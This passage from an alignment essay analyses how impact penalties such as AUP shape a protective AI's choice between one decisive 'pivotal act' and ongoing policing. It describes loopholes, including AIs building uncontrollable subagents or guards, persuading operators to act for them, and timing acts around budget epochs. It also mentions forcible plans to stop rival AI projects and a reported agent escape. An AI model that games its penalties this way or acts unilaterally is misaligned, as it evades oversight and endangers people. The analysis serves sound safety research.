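In the 2014 proof, the maximum force is 1, so the fuel a controller uses (force added up over time) can never exceed the time it spends acting. The two are equal if the controller always uses either full force or none. So if the control that uses the least fuel has this pattern, no other control can spend less time acting.

Nagahara and colleagues also explain why they need a maximum force. Suppose a controller directly sets the speed of a cart that has to move ten meters. It could run the cart at 1 meter per second for ten seconds, at 10 for one second, or at 1,000 for a hundredth of a second. If the controller is penalized only for the time it spends acting, faster is always better, so there is no best solution. As the speed increases, the solutions approach a single, infinitely sharp push.

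In every version of the cart example, the cart's speed summed over time is ten meters. A penalty on that sum would be the same for the gentle trip and the violent one, and only the penalty on time spent acting favors the violent trip. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about harder problems. Minimizing fuel and minimizing time spent acting have the same solutions under certain conditions, but outside those conditions the control that uses the least fuel may never switch off.

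Penalizing each action or each moment of activity therefore generally favors concentrated action, and not only in AI or with impact penalties. But the parallels from economics and engineering support occasional interventions rather than one decisive act. The shop keeps reordering because its stock runs down again. When disturbances keep pushing a system off course, Nagahara and colleagues use a controller that switches on again from time to time. A protective AI that keeps facing new rival projects is in much the same position, unless its act removes the source of the danger.

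Such an AI might intervene rarely and on a medium scale. Suppose that it could safely let problems build up for ten periods and then deal with them in one action of impact 10. Ten of these actions cost 100 + 10c. With c at 0.51, that is about 105, well below the 150.51 for the larger decisive act. The fixed charge would have to exceed about 5.6 before that act became the cheapest option. (The original act, with an impact of 60, still wins.)

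Acting rarely also has a practical drawback that none of these totals includes. *Robust maximum hands-off optimal control* warns that controls that rarely act usually handle uncertainty poorly. An AI that intervenes only once cannot correct a mistake with a later intervention.

### Preparing the world for later tasks

Yudkowsky noticed a version of the summation argument in the mid-2010s. Arbital's page on low impact describes an AI that receives one task after another and minimizes its impact across all of them. Such an AI might do something drastic in the first round so that its later actions count for less.

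His example is the weather, which is chaotic. A tiny disturbance today can make the difference between a storm and a calm day months later, so even painting a car eventually changes the weather. A crude penalty counts all those changes as impact. The AI might therefore build a weather-control system during its first painting job. That job would disturb the weather anyway, but once the AI controlled the weather, later jobs would no longer disturb it.

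The arithmetic is the same as for the decisive act. In a made-up example where each job disturbed the weather by 5 and the control system had an impact of 40, building the system would lower the total impact if the AI expected more than eight further jobs. Arbital also mentions that the AI might influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact.

This version is harder to guard against than a choice between policing and a decisive act. Controlling the weather is not part of painting cars, so people could choose every task carefully and still get a drastic act they never considered. This version also applies to AIs with no protective job, if they expect to be busy for a long time.

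An obvious remedy is to have the AI count each task's impact separately. A protective AI that worked under monthly orders and considered only the current month would compare an impact of 1 for policing with 60 for the single large act, and would choose policing. If it did this every month, the summed impact of policing would never lead it to choose the act.

But Yudkowsky was discussing impact across tasks because separate accounts also have a loophole. In Armstrong's example, two AIs would each take over the other's work if needed. Similarly, an AI with separate accounts could use its first task to build a backup that would take over the second, and its own work on the second would then count as having almost no impact. To close this loophole, the AI has to consider how its work on one task will affect the impact of later ones, which makes controlling the weather attractive again. Arbital's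 page does not offer a solution.

### Building an automated guard

The backup AI example suggests a third way to do the protective job: the AI could build an automated guard and let it do the policing. Suppose building the guard has an impact of 20. If the penalty does not count the guard's later actions against the AI, the total is 20, which is lower than the 60 for the decisive act and the 100 for the AI doing the policing itself.

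The penalty treats building the guard as one modest act, but the guard then keeps intervening for 100 periods, with as much impact as the policing had before. Building the guard incurs a smaller penalty than the decisive act as long as the penalty counts less than 40% of the impact of the guard's policing.

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) showed how an AI could arrange this. A subagent is a machine or program that an AI creates and that then acts independently. In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns a reward when it or another robot reaches a blue button. The penalty is a simple form of AUP with one extra goal, reaching a red button, so the robot incurs a penalty whenever an action changes how quickly it could reach the red button.

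The robot has the parts for a second robot. It assembles everything but the legs, programs the new robot to stand still for two turns and then act freely, and attaches the legs last. None of these steps changes how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, so none of them incurs a penalty. The first robot then does nothing. If the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, doing nothing is never penalized, so the first robot's total penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

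Comparing the world with one in which the first robot had never acted helps only partly, because the penalty still depends on the first robot's own abilities. In one of Armstrong's layouts, the route to the blue button runs close to the red one, so the first robot would incur a penalty by walking there itself. It incurs none if it stays where it is and sends the second robot, so a robot can get a strictly lower penalty by building a subagent than by doing the job itself.

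The trick requires the builder to give up some control. If the builder could order the second robot to go south, it could use that robot to reach the red button, and the penalty would count this as power. The builder therefore gets a smaller penalty for making a machine that ignores its orders. This incentive is alarming in a protective AI, because the guard with the lowest penalty might be one that nobody can call off.

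If impact is measured against a world in which the first robot never acted, the second robot still has to avoid pressing the red button, because the first robot could benefit from that. But this restriction is much looser than the original one, since AUP limits the first robot's *ability* to change things, while the second robot only has to avoid making certain changes.

People might ask for something similar on purpose. In an online discussion of task AIs, one participant suggested a pivotal command telling the AI to give its operators the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, while disrupting the existing order as little as possible and interpreting the request as intended.

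This command also gives the AI a single task instead of prolonged policing. The AI delivers a tool for shutting projects down, and the operators decide when to use it. If the penalty leaves out the later shutdowns, the AI has an incentive to make the handover unobtrusive but little incentive to make each shutdown gentle. If the penalty covers every foreseeable shutdown, the AI may prefer to deliver a weaker tool than the operators wanted. The request for minimal disruption could reasonably mean either, so the outcome depends largely on the instruction to interpret it as intended.

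The command has an advantage over an autonomous guard because people make each decision. AUP might help preserve this advantage. If the operators would shut down whatever the AI told them to, the penalty would count their new power as an increase in the AI's own abilities. It would count that power much less if they decided for themselves, so the AI would have a reason to leave them independent. But Naiff and Goel point out that an AI could get around a penalty by persuading a person to act for it, just as it could by building a subagent, so the operators' independence would need protection.

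### Which penalties would count the guard's work

A penalty is more likely to cover the automated guard's actions if it measures the state of the world rather than the abilities of the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed one that tracks billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and compares their values with what they would have been without the AI. If a guard closes laboratories, many of these facts change, and the measure counts those changes even though the AI didn't close the laboratories itself.

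Relative reachability, a penalty by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, measures impact as loss of the ability to reach states of the world. Armstrong found that it also works when the AI builds subagents, if the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted. For example, if an AI built an independent guard that destroyed every chip factory, the AI could no longer reach states in which those factories were running, so it would be penalized. Naiff and Goel caution that a guard could help its builder gain power, and that a very powerful AI could change a great deal while keeping its ability to reach almost any state.

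AUP does worst of the three. It was supposed to keep the AI from becoming powerful, but an independent subagent can be powerful without adding to the AI's own abilities. Armstrong judged that subagents would mostly neutralize AUP even with the better baseline. If the baseline is instead doing nothing at that moment, subagents can get around all three penalties, because the AI that built them can sit idle.

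Defenders of AUP have replied that making a capable helper increases the builder's own abilities, so it might incur a larger penalty than doing the job directly. This is plausible for an obedient helper but less convincing for Armstrong's second robot, which he programmed so that the builder's abilities stay the same at every step. His grid is a toy world, however, and a real penalty would track many goals at once. He argues that an intelligent AI could still satisfy most of the constraints, and that it would only need to get the penalty below that for doing the work itself, not down to zero.

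It would be natural to count the guard's abilities as the builder's, but the penalty would then need a definition of a subagent. Armstrong points out that the builder could create something as simple as a rolling boulder. It makes little sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it decided to go somewhere else. A commenter on his post compared the problem to a child breaking a vase. The parents' responsibility depends on the child's age and much else, and the commenter doubted that a compact formula could settle such questions in the real world. Turner disagreed and considered responsibility a distraction.

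A penalty that counted all of the guard's foreseeable work would add 100 for policing to the 20 for construction. The guard's total of 120 would be the highest penalty of the three options, and the AI would go back to choosing the decisive act.

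## The argument that penalties favor many small acts

In the totals above, an impact of 60 counts as exactly sixty times as bad as an impact of 1, but many people would call it worse. Closing sixty laboratories in one morning could start a war, whereas closing one a month for five years might bring complaints. Designers can build this judgment into the AI's objective with a convex penalty, which rises faster than impact does. Such a penalty can reverse the choice between a decisive act and policing.

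### The shape of the penalty

One convex penalty squares each impact before adding them up. The decisive act has an impact of 60, so its penalty is 3,600. Each period of policing still has a penalty of 1, so 100 periods add up to 100, and the AI chooses policing. A more extreme rule counts only the largest single impact. The penalty is then 60 for the act and 1 for policing, however long the danger lasts.

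Much less curvature is enough to make the penalty favor policing. If the penalty raises each impact to a power k, the penalty for policing stays at 100 and the penalty for the act rises to 60ᵏ, which passes 100 when k is about 1.125. At that power, doubling an impact multiplies its penalty by about 2.18 instead of 2. Nobody can measure impact precisely enough to notice that difference, so a small error in how designers scale large impacts could decide which option the AI prefers.

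If the penalty still adds up over time, policing eventually incurs a larger penalty than the decisive intervention. The danger has to last more than 3,600 periods for this to happen if the steps are squared, compared with 60 for the plain sum. If the danger has no end date, only something like the largest-step rule favors policing permanently. But under that rule, once the AI has taken one step of 5, every later step of up to 5 adds no penalty.

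Armstrong and Levinstein's measure that tracks billions of facts also uses a maximum. R is the most that the AI's presence changes the probability of any combination of those facts. They picture the AI as having to stay inside a box around the world as it would be without the AI. But the maximum is taken over combinations of facts, not over the AI's actions, so it gives policing no automatic advantage.

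A convex penalty discourages large steps but not necessarily large results. If the AI could perform the decisive act in sixty steps of 1, the squares would add up to 60, less than the 100 for policing. With 600 steps of 0.1, the total would be 6. (Under Turner's plain sum, finer steps never lower the total.) Designers could prevent some of this by squaring the AI's total impact for each month instead of the impact of each step, but the AI could still spread the act over sixty months.

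Under a convex penalty, an AI can keep its total small by spreading an act over many steps, but only if the act doesn't need surprise. An AI that closed the world's chip factories one at a time, for example, would give the owners of the rest plenty of warning.

AUP discourages some slow versions, because it compares each step with stopping just before it. In one of Turner's toy grids, an agent had to cross a dog's path without running over the dog. It waited to cross until near the end of its plan, because stopping in the path would have done harm. A half-finished decisive act might similarly leave the world in a dangerous state, and the steps into that state would then have high penalties. AUP handles plans awkwardly when their impact is high only partway through, which Turner lists as an open problem.

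### A budget measured in paperclips

AUP adds up impact, but its budget can rule out a large act entirely. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner measures impact against a reference action, in which a device uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. Designers choose a number N, and the AI's budget is N times the impact of that action. The AI adds up the penalties for its plan, divides the sum by the budget, and subtracts the result from its ordinary score u.

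Since u can't exceed 1, an action whose penalty is larger than the whole budget scores below 0 even if it succeeds completely. Doing nothing has no penalty and never scores below 0, so the AI never chooses such an action, however useful it would be.

The budget depends on the size of the reference action, so the AI could loosen it by making paperclips more disruptive. Turner gives a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the AI expects to have this effect, which rules the action out. In case one paperclip has an unusually large impact, he suggests measuring fifty similar actions and taking the smallest result above zero.

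A commenter raised the opposite worry. People might be used to the paperclip but become slightly more likely to switch the AI off after it did anything else. Being switched off would greatly change what the AI could achieve, so the penalty for every other action might exceed the budget. That would rule out policing as well as the decisive act.

The AI's budget resets at the start of each epoch, a long stretch of time that the designers fix in advance. As an example, suppose the impacts of 60 and 1 are measured in multiples of the reference action's impact, although a real inspection would surely have as much impact as a great many paperclips. Suppose also that N is 50, an epoch lasts 25 periods, and keeping the world safe until the end of an epoch is worth 1.

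The decisive act has a penalty of 60/50, or 1.2, so the AI never performs it. Policing for an epoch has a penalty of 25/50, leaving a score of 0.5, which is better than doing nothing, so the AI polices in every epoch. After 100 periods it has had an impact of 100, twice its budget, without exceeding the budget in any epoch, and it could continue forever.

With longer epochs, the same formula has the opposite effect. If one epoch covered all 100 periods, policing would have a penalty of 2 and the AI would do nothing. Raising N to 70 would then permit the decisive act, with a penalty of about 0.86, but not the policing. Turner's example of an epoch is 100 years, which is longer than many dangers last. AUP's budget therefore pushes a protective AI toward endless small acts only if the danger outlasts the epoch.

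A more capable AI can also do more with the same budget. Turner expected an AI with a solar system's worth of computing hardware to keep roughly the same budget but perhaps make several times as many paperclips. A stronger AI may also find a decisive act gentle enough to fit within a budget that rules out every decisive act a weaker AI can think of.

### The unlucky button

Even within one epoch, an AI may keep acting long after the point where its plans seemed to end. In Turner's button example, each press has a penalty of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.5, so the agent never plans more than five presses. But an unlucky agent keeps pressing after the fifth, because each new plan leaves out the earlier penalties.

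With Turner's fix of carrying past penalties forward, a sixth press after five failures would score 0.5 − 0.6, or −0.1. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent stops.

A guard can be unlucky in the same way. Suppose the epoch is long, N is 50, and the AI expects the danger to end after 30 periods. Policing until then has a penalty of 0.6 and leaves a score of 0.4. Now suppose the danger is still there after 30 periods and the AI again expects it to last 30 more. If the AI drops its past penalties, it calculates 0.4 again and continues. If it carries them forward, the score is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, and it stops policing.

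That is right for the button but may be disastrous for a guard. The AI would leave because of what it had already done, although the danger was as great as before. It would also return to duty when the next epoch cleared its record.

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a more general reason to keep a running total. An agent that combines its objectives in fixed proportions can choose its next action from its present situation alone. An agent that has to meet a threshold, such as a limit on total impact, also needs to know how much it has accumulated so far. But keeping a running total doesn't guarantee a good choice. In the paper's example, an agent with a threshold of 0.88 on its first objective followed a policy that was worse on average than another available policy.

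### How much impact to allow

Turner later examined how designers should decide how much impact to permit. He compared a limit on impact with a scaled penalty. Under the limit, the AI takes the highest-scoring plan whose impact is no greater than some number. Under the scaled penalty, it takes the plan with the highest value of u − μR.

He explained the scaled penalty with a choice of chores. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. Somebody who values an hour at $10 should mow the lawn, because the route adds only $25 for three more hours, or about $8.33 an hour, even though it averages $11.25 an hour overall.

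An AI chooses among plans in the same way. When μ is very high, it does nothing. As μ falls, it first adopts the plan with the most benefit per unit of impact, and it moves to a more disruptive plan only when the extra benefit justifies the extra impact. Turner proved that each move yields less extra benefit per unit of extra impact than the one before. When μ is low enough, the AI takes the highest-scoring plan, even if that plan is catastrophic.

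The worsening returns can give designers a safety margin. Suppose that acceptable plans have an impact of at most 10, that every catastrophe has an impact of at least 100, and that the best acceptable plan scores 0.3 more than the worst. Once μ is below 0.03, the best acceptable plan's penalty is less than 0.3, so it beats every plan that scores too low to be acceptable. A catastrophe scores at most 1 before the penalty, and its penalty is more than 1 while μ is above 0.01, so it does worse than doing nothing. Designers could lower μ from 0.03, where the AI becomes useful, to 0.01 before a catastrophe could become its best plan. The margin is therefore a factor of 3, and a finer calculation raises it to 4.5 if the worst acceptable plan scores 0.4.

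This partly answers Armstrong and Levinstein's fear that one more small reduction in μ might skip the useful range. If designers start with μ high enough and halve it each time, they can't skip a range whose highest value is three times its lowest. Turner suggests starting at a setting that permits about as much impact as making one paperclip. Halving μ twenty times from there would permit about a million times as much.

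Designers don't know in advance which plans each new setting permits, so Turner wants them to stop as soon as the AI is useful. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected that the scheme invites people to be greedy and keep going. Turner agreed but knew of no reliable way to find the lowest workable setting automatically.

The tenfold gap is plausible when the task is to make paperclips, but much less so when the acceptable plan is itself a pivotal act. If that act has an impact of 60, every catastrophe would need an impact of at least 600. But machines that can disable every rival AI project can probably disable governments too. AUP counts the AI's gain in ability whether or not the AI misuses it, so the penalties for the pivotal act and a catastrophe might be quite similar. With the scores in the example, Turner's guarantee no longer holds if any catastrophe has less than three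 times the impact of the acceptable plans. Designers could then no longer show that the AI would choose well, although it still might.

Small acts fare better than one decisive intervention only if the penalty measures their impact over short spans. If taking over the world has an impact of 90, that is 90 times the impact of one period of policing and 3.6 times that of a 25-period epoch. Over 100 periods, the total impact of policing exceeds that of the takeover, so small acts lose their advantage.

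Small acts also give people more chances to correct μ. *AGI Ruin* argues that aligning a powerful AI would be feasible with a century of unlimited retries, but that people will have to get it right on the first critical try. Lowering μ gradually gives people retries while the AI's mistakes are small. But the first setting that permits a pivotal act is also the first real test of that act.

### From doing nothing straight to danger

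Turner's margin requires that some of the acceptable plans score well for their impact. A protective AI may have no such plan, because incomplete protection can be nearly worthless. For example, shutting down nine of ten dangerous projects achieves little if the tenth ends the world.

Suppose the AI can choose between a careful act, which has an impact of 60 and a score of 0.6, and taking over the world, which has an impact of 90 and a score of 1. The careful act scores less because it might miss a project. Doing nothing scores 0. The table shows what happens as designers lower μ.

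| μ | Careful act | Takeover | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | −0.12 | −0.08 | Do nothing |
| 0.011 | −0.06 | 0.01 | Take over |
| 0.009 | 0.06 | 0.19 | Take over |

No value of μ makes the AI choose the careful act. The careful act gains 0.01 for each of its 60 units of impact, while the takeover's 30 additional units gain about 0.0133 each. Whenever μ is low enough to make the careful act worthwhile, the takeover is better still, so reducing μ more slowly would not help.

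If the careful act scored 0.8 instead, the AI would choose it for any μ between about 0.0067 and 0.0133. So the AI's jump to the dangerous act comes from increasing returns, where the last bit of protection is worth more than the first. Painting cars is a safer task in this respect, since painting half of them is worth about half as much as painting them all.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, found the same pattern in an experiment with learning agents. In one game, a submarine collects treasure, and the more valuable treasures lie farther away. The game has ten best trade-offs between treasure and travel time. An agent trained on a weighted sum of these objectives found only the two trade-offs at the extremes, across eleven different weightings. A method that learns many trade-offs at once found nine. In a second game, with a different and unknown set of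 trade-offs, the weighted sum did better than another common rule, so whether it fails depends on the shape of the problem.

A limit would avoid the jump in the protective AI's case, because any limit from 60 up to just below 90 would allow the careful act but not the takeover. Turner showed that limits can lead an AI to choose every plan that scaled penalties can, plus some that they can't. However, a limit does not penalize impact below it, so an AI with a limit of 89 would use all 89 to make success very slightly more likely. Designers would also need to know where to set the limit.

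Naiff and Goel consider it an open problem to turn even a correct impact penalty into a satisfactory constraint. They compare the trade-off between reward and impact to an investor's choice between return and risk, and suggest that an AI should perhaps avoid any plan if another plan is better on one measure and no worse on the other. This is a sensible minimum, but it would allow both the careful act and the takeover.

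Armstrong and Levinstein had a deeper worry about lowering μ, which was that in many cases a low-impact AI might be unable to achieve anything at all. People would report and discuss whatever it did, and the news might affect AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. Policing would have this problem from its first day, because the first inspection would reveal that the guard exists. That inspection might have an impact of 40 even if every later one had an impact of 1. The squared impacts would then add up to 1,699, still well below 3,600 for the single act, but a cap of 30 on each step would keep the guard from ever starting.

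### Adjusting the penalty as the AI works

A recent method derived from AUP changes the penalty strength during use. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) object that AUP has no principled way to set this strength. In their system, several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score each action the main AI proposes and also score a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The more their scores for the two differ, the larger the penalty.

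The system raises the penalty strength after each violation and lowers it slightly after each safe action. People choose a target violation rate. If the target is 5%, one violation raises the penalty strength by as much as nineteen safe actions lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the average violation rate over a long run ends up at or below the target. They tested the method on software tasks with a strong agent they had deliberately made hostile. Weaker overseers constrained it, and the violation rates closely matched the targets.

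This works much better for policing than for a decisive act. A guard that makes a hundred inspections gives the system a hundred chances to learn, and people might tolerate five bad inspections, but a decisive act gives the system only one chance. The guarantee also covers only how often things go wrong. Each violation counts for at most 1, however severe it is, so a single catastrophe among a thousand harmless actions would barely change the average. The guarantee gives the people who choose the AI's job a reason to prefer policing, but it doesn't give the AI one.

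### Small impacts that add up

The main objection to all these schemes is that a long series of small acts can change the world as much as one large act. A penalty that measures each step separately, or resets its running total every few years, leaves out most of that change. An AI meant to have low impact might therefore slowly transform the world.

The problem gets worse with several AIs, because caps and convex penalties reward dividing the work among machines as well as into steps. Under the squared penalty, one AI would have a penalty of 3,600 for the decisive act, while sixty AIs that each contributed an impact of 1 would each have a penalty of 1. Similarly, an impact budget of 50 would prevent a single AI from performing the act, but two AIs with that budget could each do half of it.

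To address the danger from a series of low-impact AIs, Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce, so that it has no reason to plan its work around theirs. However, the two AIs that aimed the laser at the asteroid were indifferent to each other in much the same way, which is how they had a large impact together. Indifference makes AIs less likely to conspire, but doesn't stop their separate effects from adding up. Armstrong and Levinstein call it a patch for one problem. They warn that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

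Designers could instead give all the AIs one shared account. If two AIs each contribute 30 to the decisive act, their total of 60 exceeds a joint budget of 50, so they can't perform it. This fails for Armstrong's pair of AIs that would each take over if the other stopped. Each has a measured impact of about 0, so their total stays at about 0 however much they do. To detect their combined impact, the designers would have to compare the world with one in which none of the AIs was running.

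### A lifetime ledger

Another reply is to keep one running total of all the AI's impact and never reset it. The AI could then no longer police forever on a budget that keeps resetting, or exploit the end of an epoch. Turner acknowledges that AUP's penalty captures less long-term impact as an epoch nears its end, so an AI might wait until then to act, or build something that delays the effects until the epoch is over.

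But if the ledger simply adds up impacts, it brings back the argument for the decisive act. A lifetime limit between 60 and 100 would permit that act and forbid 100 periods of policing. A ledger that adds up squared impacts avoids this. With a limit of 200, it would permit 200 periods of policing and still forbid the act, which would count as 3,600. If the danger lasted longer, though, the guard would have to stop in period 201. People could raise the limit, but they would then be renewing the guard's budget themselves, and its job might grow.

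A ledger that never resets is also difficult to fit into AUP. Turner doubted that designers could simply make an epoch infinitely long, because this would probably upset the long-term part of the penalty. He also disliked having the AI always plan a fixed number of steps ahead, because it could then abandon a plan without having learned anything new. As a partial remedy for AIs that wait out an epoch, he mentioned that people could commit to shutting down any AI that stays idle for a long time and then resumes work, but he was unsure how far to trust this.

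Designers might combine a lifetime limit with a cap on each step. With a lifetime limit of 120 and a cap of 5, the AI could police for all 100 periods but could not perform the decisive act all at once. It could still spread the act over twelve steps of 5, and if the penalties are simply added up, it would prefer to, since the total would be 60 rather than the 100 for policing. This combination favors policing only if the decisive act would fail when done slowly.

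## The case for lasting protection instead of a single act

Some people object to a decisive act for reasons mostly unrelated to how an AI adds up impact. They expect the plan to do harm long before anyone carries it out, or they doubt that a single act would protect the world for long.

### Planning to stop every rival by force

In 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, criticized the idea that the first group to build a safe and very capable AI should use it to shut down all the others. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously held this view. He had in mind methods such as hacking into competitors' computers to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their chips, and threatening them until they gave up.

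A company with such a plan would have to hire people who were willing to attack other companies, or at least to work with those who were. Critch expected them to be hostile to outsiders and, as the company grew, suspicious of one another. If they built the AI, they would feel pressure to use it before somebody stopped them. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, adds that their chief executive would have reason to be nervous, because employees willing to invade other companies for the greater good might decide that their own employer was the problem and leave with its files.

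The plan would also make other companies more dangerous. A company that expects a rival to destroy its hardware has a strong reason to finish first and may take more risks to do so.

These harms begin before the AI acts, so an impact penalty may miss them. If R compares the actual world with one in which nobody ever switched the AI on, it leaves out whatever frightened rivals did before the AI was switched on, because they would have done it in both worlds.

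Critch also found a gap in the argument for the plan. He accepts that a badly built AI could kill everyone, and that somebody will probably build one if the world allows it. But it doesn't follow that the first group has to stop the rest by itself. While working toward such an AI, the group would probably develop other abilities that surprise people, and it could show these to influential outsiders, who might help regulate the field. Critch agrees that humanity should have ways to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to prepare them.

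Defenders of pivotal acts replied that they had considered governments but were much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading them. One complained that telling humanity to do something isn't a plan.

Events in 2026 offer evidence for both sides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives the attack by OpenAI's escaped agents as one of two reasons he now thinks the industry must slow down. Critch expected a demonstration to have roughly this effect, although nobody had planned this one. But when more than 70 British lawmakers asked their prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence, the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

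### A good outcome with no single act in it

Critch still thinks humanity needs a drastic change of course, but he objects to one person, institution or AI making the whole change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices is ready to use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI.

Critch would call it a pivotal act if one institution imposed this system on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. He thinks the process would be safer, because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier, because it wouldn't keep alarming everybody. However, he doesn't predict that people will manage the coordination.

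Yudkowsky asked in reply who would run the devices, how the operators would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He wrote that he had used the example of burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vaguer. Another commenter asked what the system would do if it were in the United States and suspected a rogue AI in China or Russia, and how often it would fire by mistake.

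The commenters also disagreed about whether anyone could keep the network itself secure. One argued that a device with fixed code, very few inputs and several computers that check one another is practically impossible to hack. Another replied that a detector of rogue AI can't be that simple, because it has to process huge amounts of data from unsafe computers and its operators have to keep updating it. A rogue AI could therefore probably find a way in, and that risk lasts as long as the detector is running.

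Yudkowsky's questions show that the outcome Critch described was not gentle, but they leave open whether several institutions would reach it more safely than one. Sharing the work would probably reduce the panic, and people could stop partway if part of it proved dangerous. But a half-finished immune system might protect very little, and a few countries that refused to join could leave large gaps in it.

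### Many contributions, none of them pivotal

Christiano went further in his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, where he called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He expects aligned AIs, meaning AIs that reliably do what people want, to lower the danger in many ordinary ways. They can speed up safety research, show people convincingly what an unaligned AI might do, and use up what he calls the "free energy" a hostile AI would need to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AIs have already fixed most of the security holes in the world's computers, a hostile one will find fewer to exploit.

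No single contribution has to be decisive. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and each of ten contributions removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first lowers the risk by two percentage points and the later ones by less, but together they cut it to about 7%. Christiano thought that the search for single pivotal acts led to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI companies should do.

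Yudkowsky had already dismissed most of the milder plans he knew of. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines people using a chatbot to post well-informed arguments on Twitter, and says this would not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

The disagreement is largely about whether the danger can be reduced a little at a time. Yudkowsky expects that one careless project could destroy even a well-prepared world. Christiano expects a hostile AI to emerge among many capable, friendly ones, so that each improvement in the defenses makes it a little less likely to succeed. The ten contributions in the example are worth having only if Christiano is right about this.

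### Standing guards and their safeguards

Other writers accept that someone may have to restrain dangerous projects for a very long time. Goertzel's AI Nanny would do this for up to 200 years. Besides being subject to a public veto on unpopular actions, it would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its intelligence. It would also have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals.

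The deadline limits how long the Nanny rules, but it also means that its rule ends with a decisive act, the transfer of control of the world to a more intelligent AI. If people had not learned by then how to build a good one, the handover would be as dangerous as a hasty launch today. Goertzel's plan relies on people using the time to learn this.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most have been good or mixed so far, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If a few people could use such a technology on their own, the world would need extremely effective "preventive policing", the ability to stop almost anyone from carrying out a catastrophic crime.

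In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings, and when something looks suspicious, an officer reviews it and can send help or a police drone. He adds that the system could blur private images and hide people's identities unless an investigation required them. Software and human supervisors would watch the officers. He also suggests running the system only with the permission of several independent parties, each of whom would see no more than necessary.

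He does not recommend installing the tags. He warns that even building such a system for emergencies is dangerous, because a tyrant could later switch it on. Policing individuals would also not be enough if states themselves were the threat, and he thinks the world would then need much stronger global governance.

Both guards would intrude far more than the light one in the running example, whose impact is 1 per period. A protective AI with an impact penalty would look for something narrower to watch than the whole population, and for now computer chips are a good candidate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes monitoring them. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also forbid keeping more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in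 2025, outside a monitored building. Monitoring chips works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them.

### How long one act lasts

In the earlier calculations, a decisive act protects people for all 100 periods of danger. Suppose instead that its effect wears off after 30 periods because the surviving researchers rebuild their projects. The AI would have to act in periods 1, 31, 61 and 91. Four acts with an impact of 60 add up to 240, compared with 100 for policing, so even a penalty that simply adds up impact now favors policing. (With squared impacts the totals are 14,400 and 100.)

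The general rule is to divide the act's impact by the number of periods it lasts, and compare the result with the impact of one period of policing. Here 60/30 is 2, twice the impact of policing. If D is the impact of the act, L the number of periods it lasts and p the impact of policing per period, the act is the better choice when

D/L < p

and the danger lasts at least as long as the act's effect. The act in the example therefore has to last more than 60 periods. If it lasted 70, doing it twice would have an impact of 120, but the AI could act once and police for the remaining 30 periods, for a total of 90.

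If a danger never ends, a permanent act always ends up with less total impact than policing. But if the act wears off and has to be repeated, both totals grow forever. In the example, the act would have twice the impact of policing, whether over 300 periods or three million.

Nobody would know in advance how long an act's protection would last. Suppose the protection has the same small chance of failing in every period, and the AI acts again whenever it fails. If the danger never ends, that chance must be below 1 in 60 (about 1.7%) per period for the act to have a lower average impact than policing. The AI would also have to notice each failure in time, so it would still need to keep watching for new projects.

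### Time pressure after the rivals are gone

Even an act that removed every rival forever might not give people much time. Thomas Cederborg argues this with a story about an AI, authorized by the UN Security Council, that permanently shuts down all other AI projects and leaves the next step to a worldwide electorate. People still have to decide what goals to give the sovereign that will follow it, and they must decide quickly because of what Cederborg calls internal time pressure. This pressure comes from inside the protected world rather than from competing projects.

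All but one of the proposals before the voters would turn out well. The exception combines everyone's preferences by a method with a hidden flaw. A sovereign with the resulting goals would give people happy lives that lasted for centuries, but after talking with it, almost nobody would want to live much longer than that. Humanity would die out over a few dozen generations. The final safety check would not prevent this, because the simulated judge is too timid to veto an outcome in which nobody suffers. People would reject the proposal at once if somebody explained the flaw, but they may run out of time before anyone finds it.

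Cederborg concludes that researchers should start looking for such flaws now, without counting on an act to give them more time. His story assumes the pressure, so it isn't evidence of how likely that pressure is. But the pressure isn't hard to imagine, since sick people would want the cures that a sovereign might provide, and politicians who controlled the protective AI might want to settle matters before the next election.

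The brain scanner has the same problem. Its researchers could use their extra time to think only if they stayed patient and outsiders let them continue. Policing would not remove this pressure either. But the argument weakens the case for the decisive act more, because much of that act's appeal was that people could take their time afterwards.

### How fast a halt would erode

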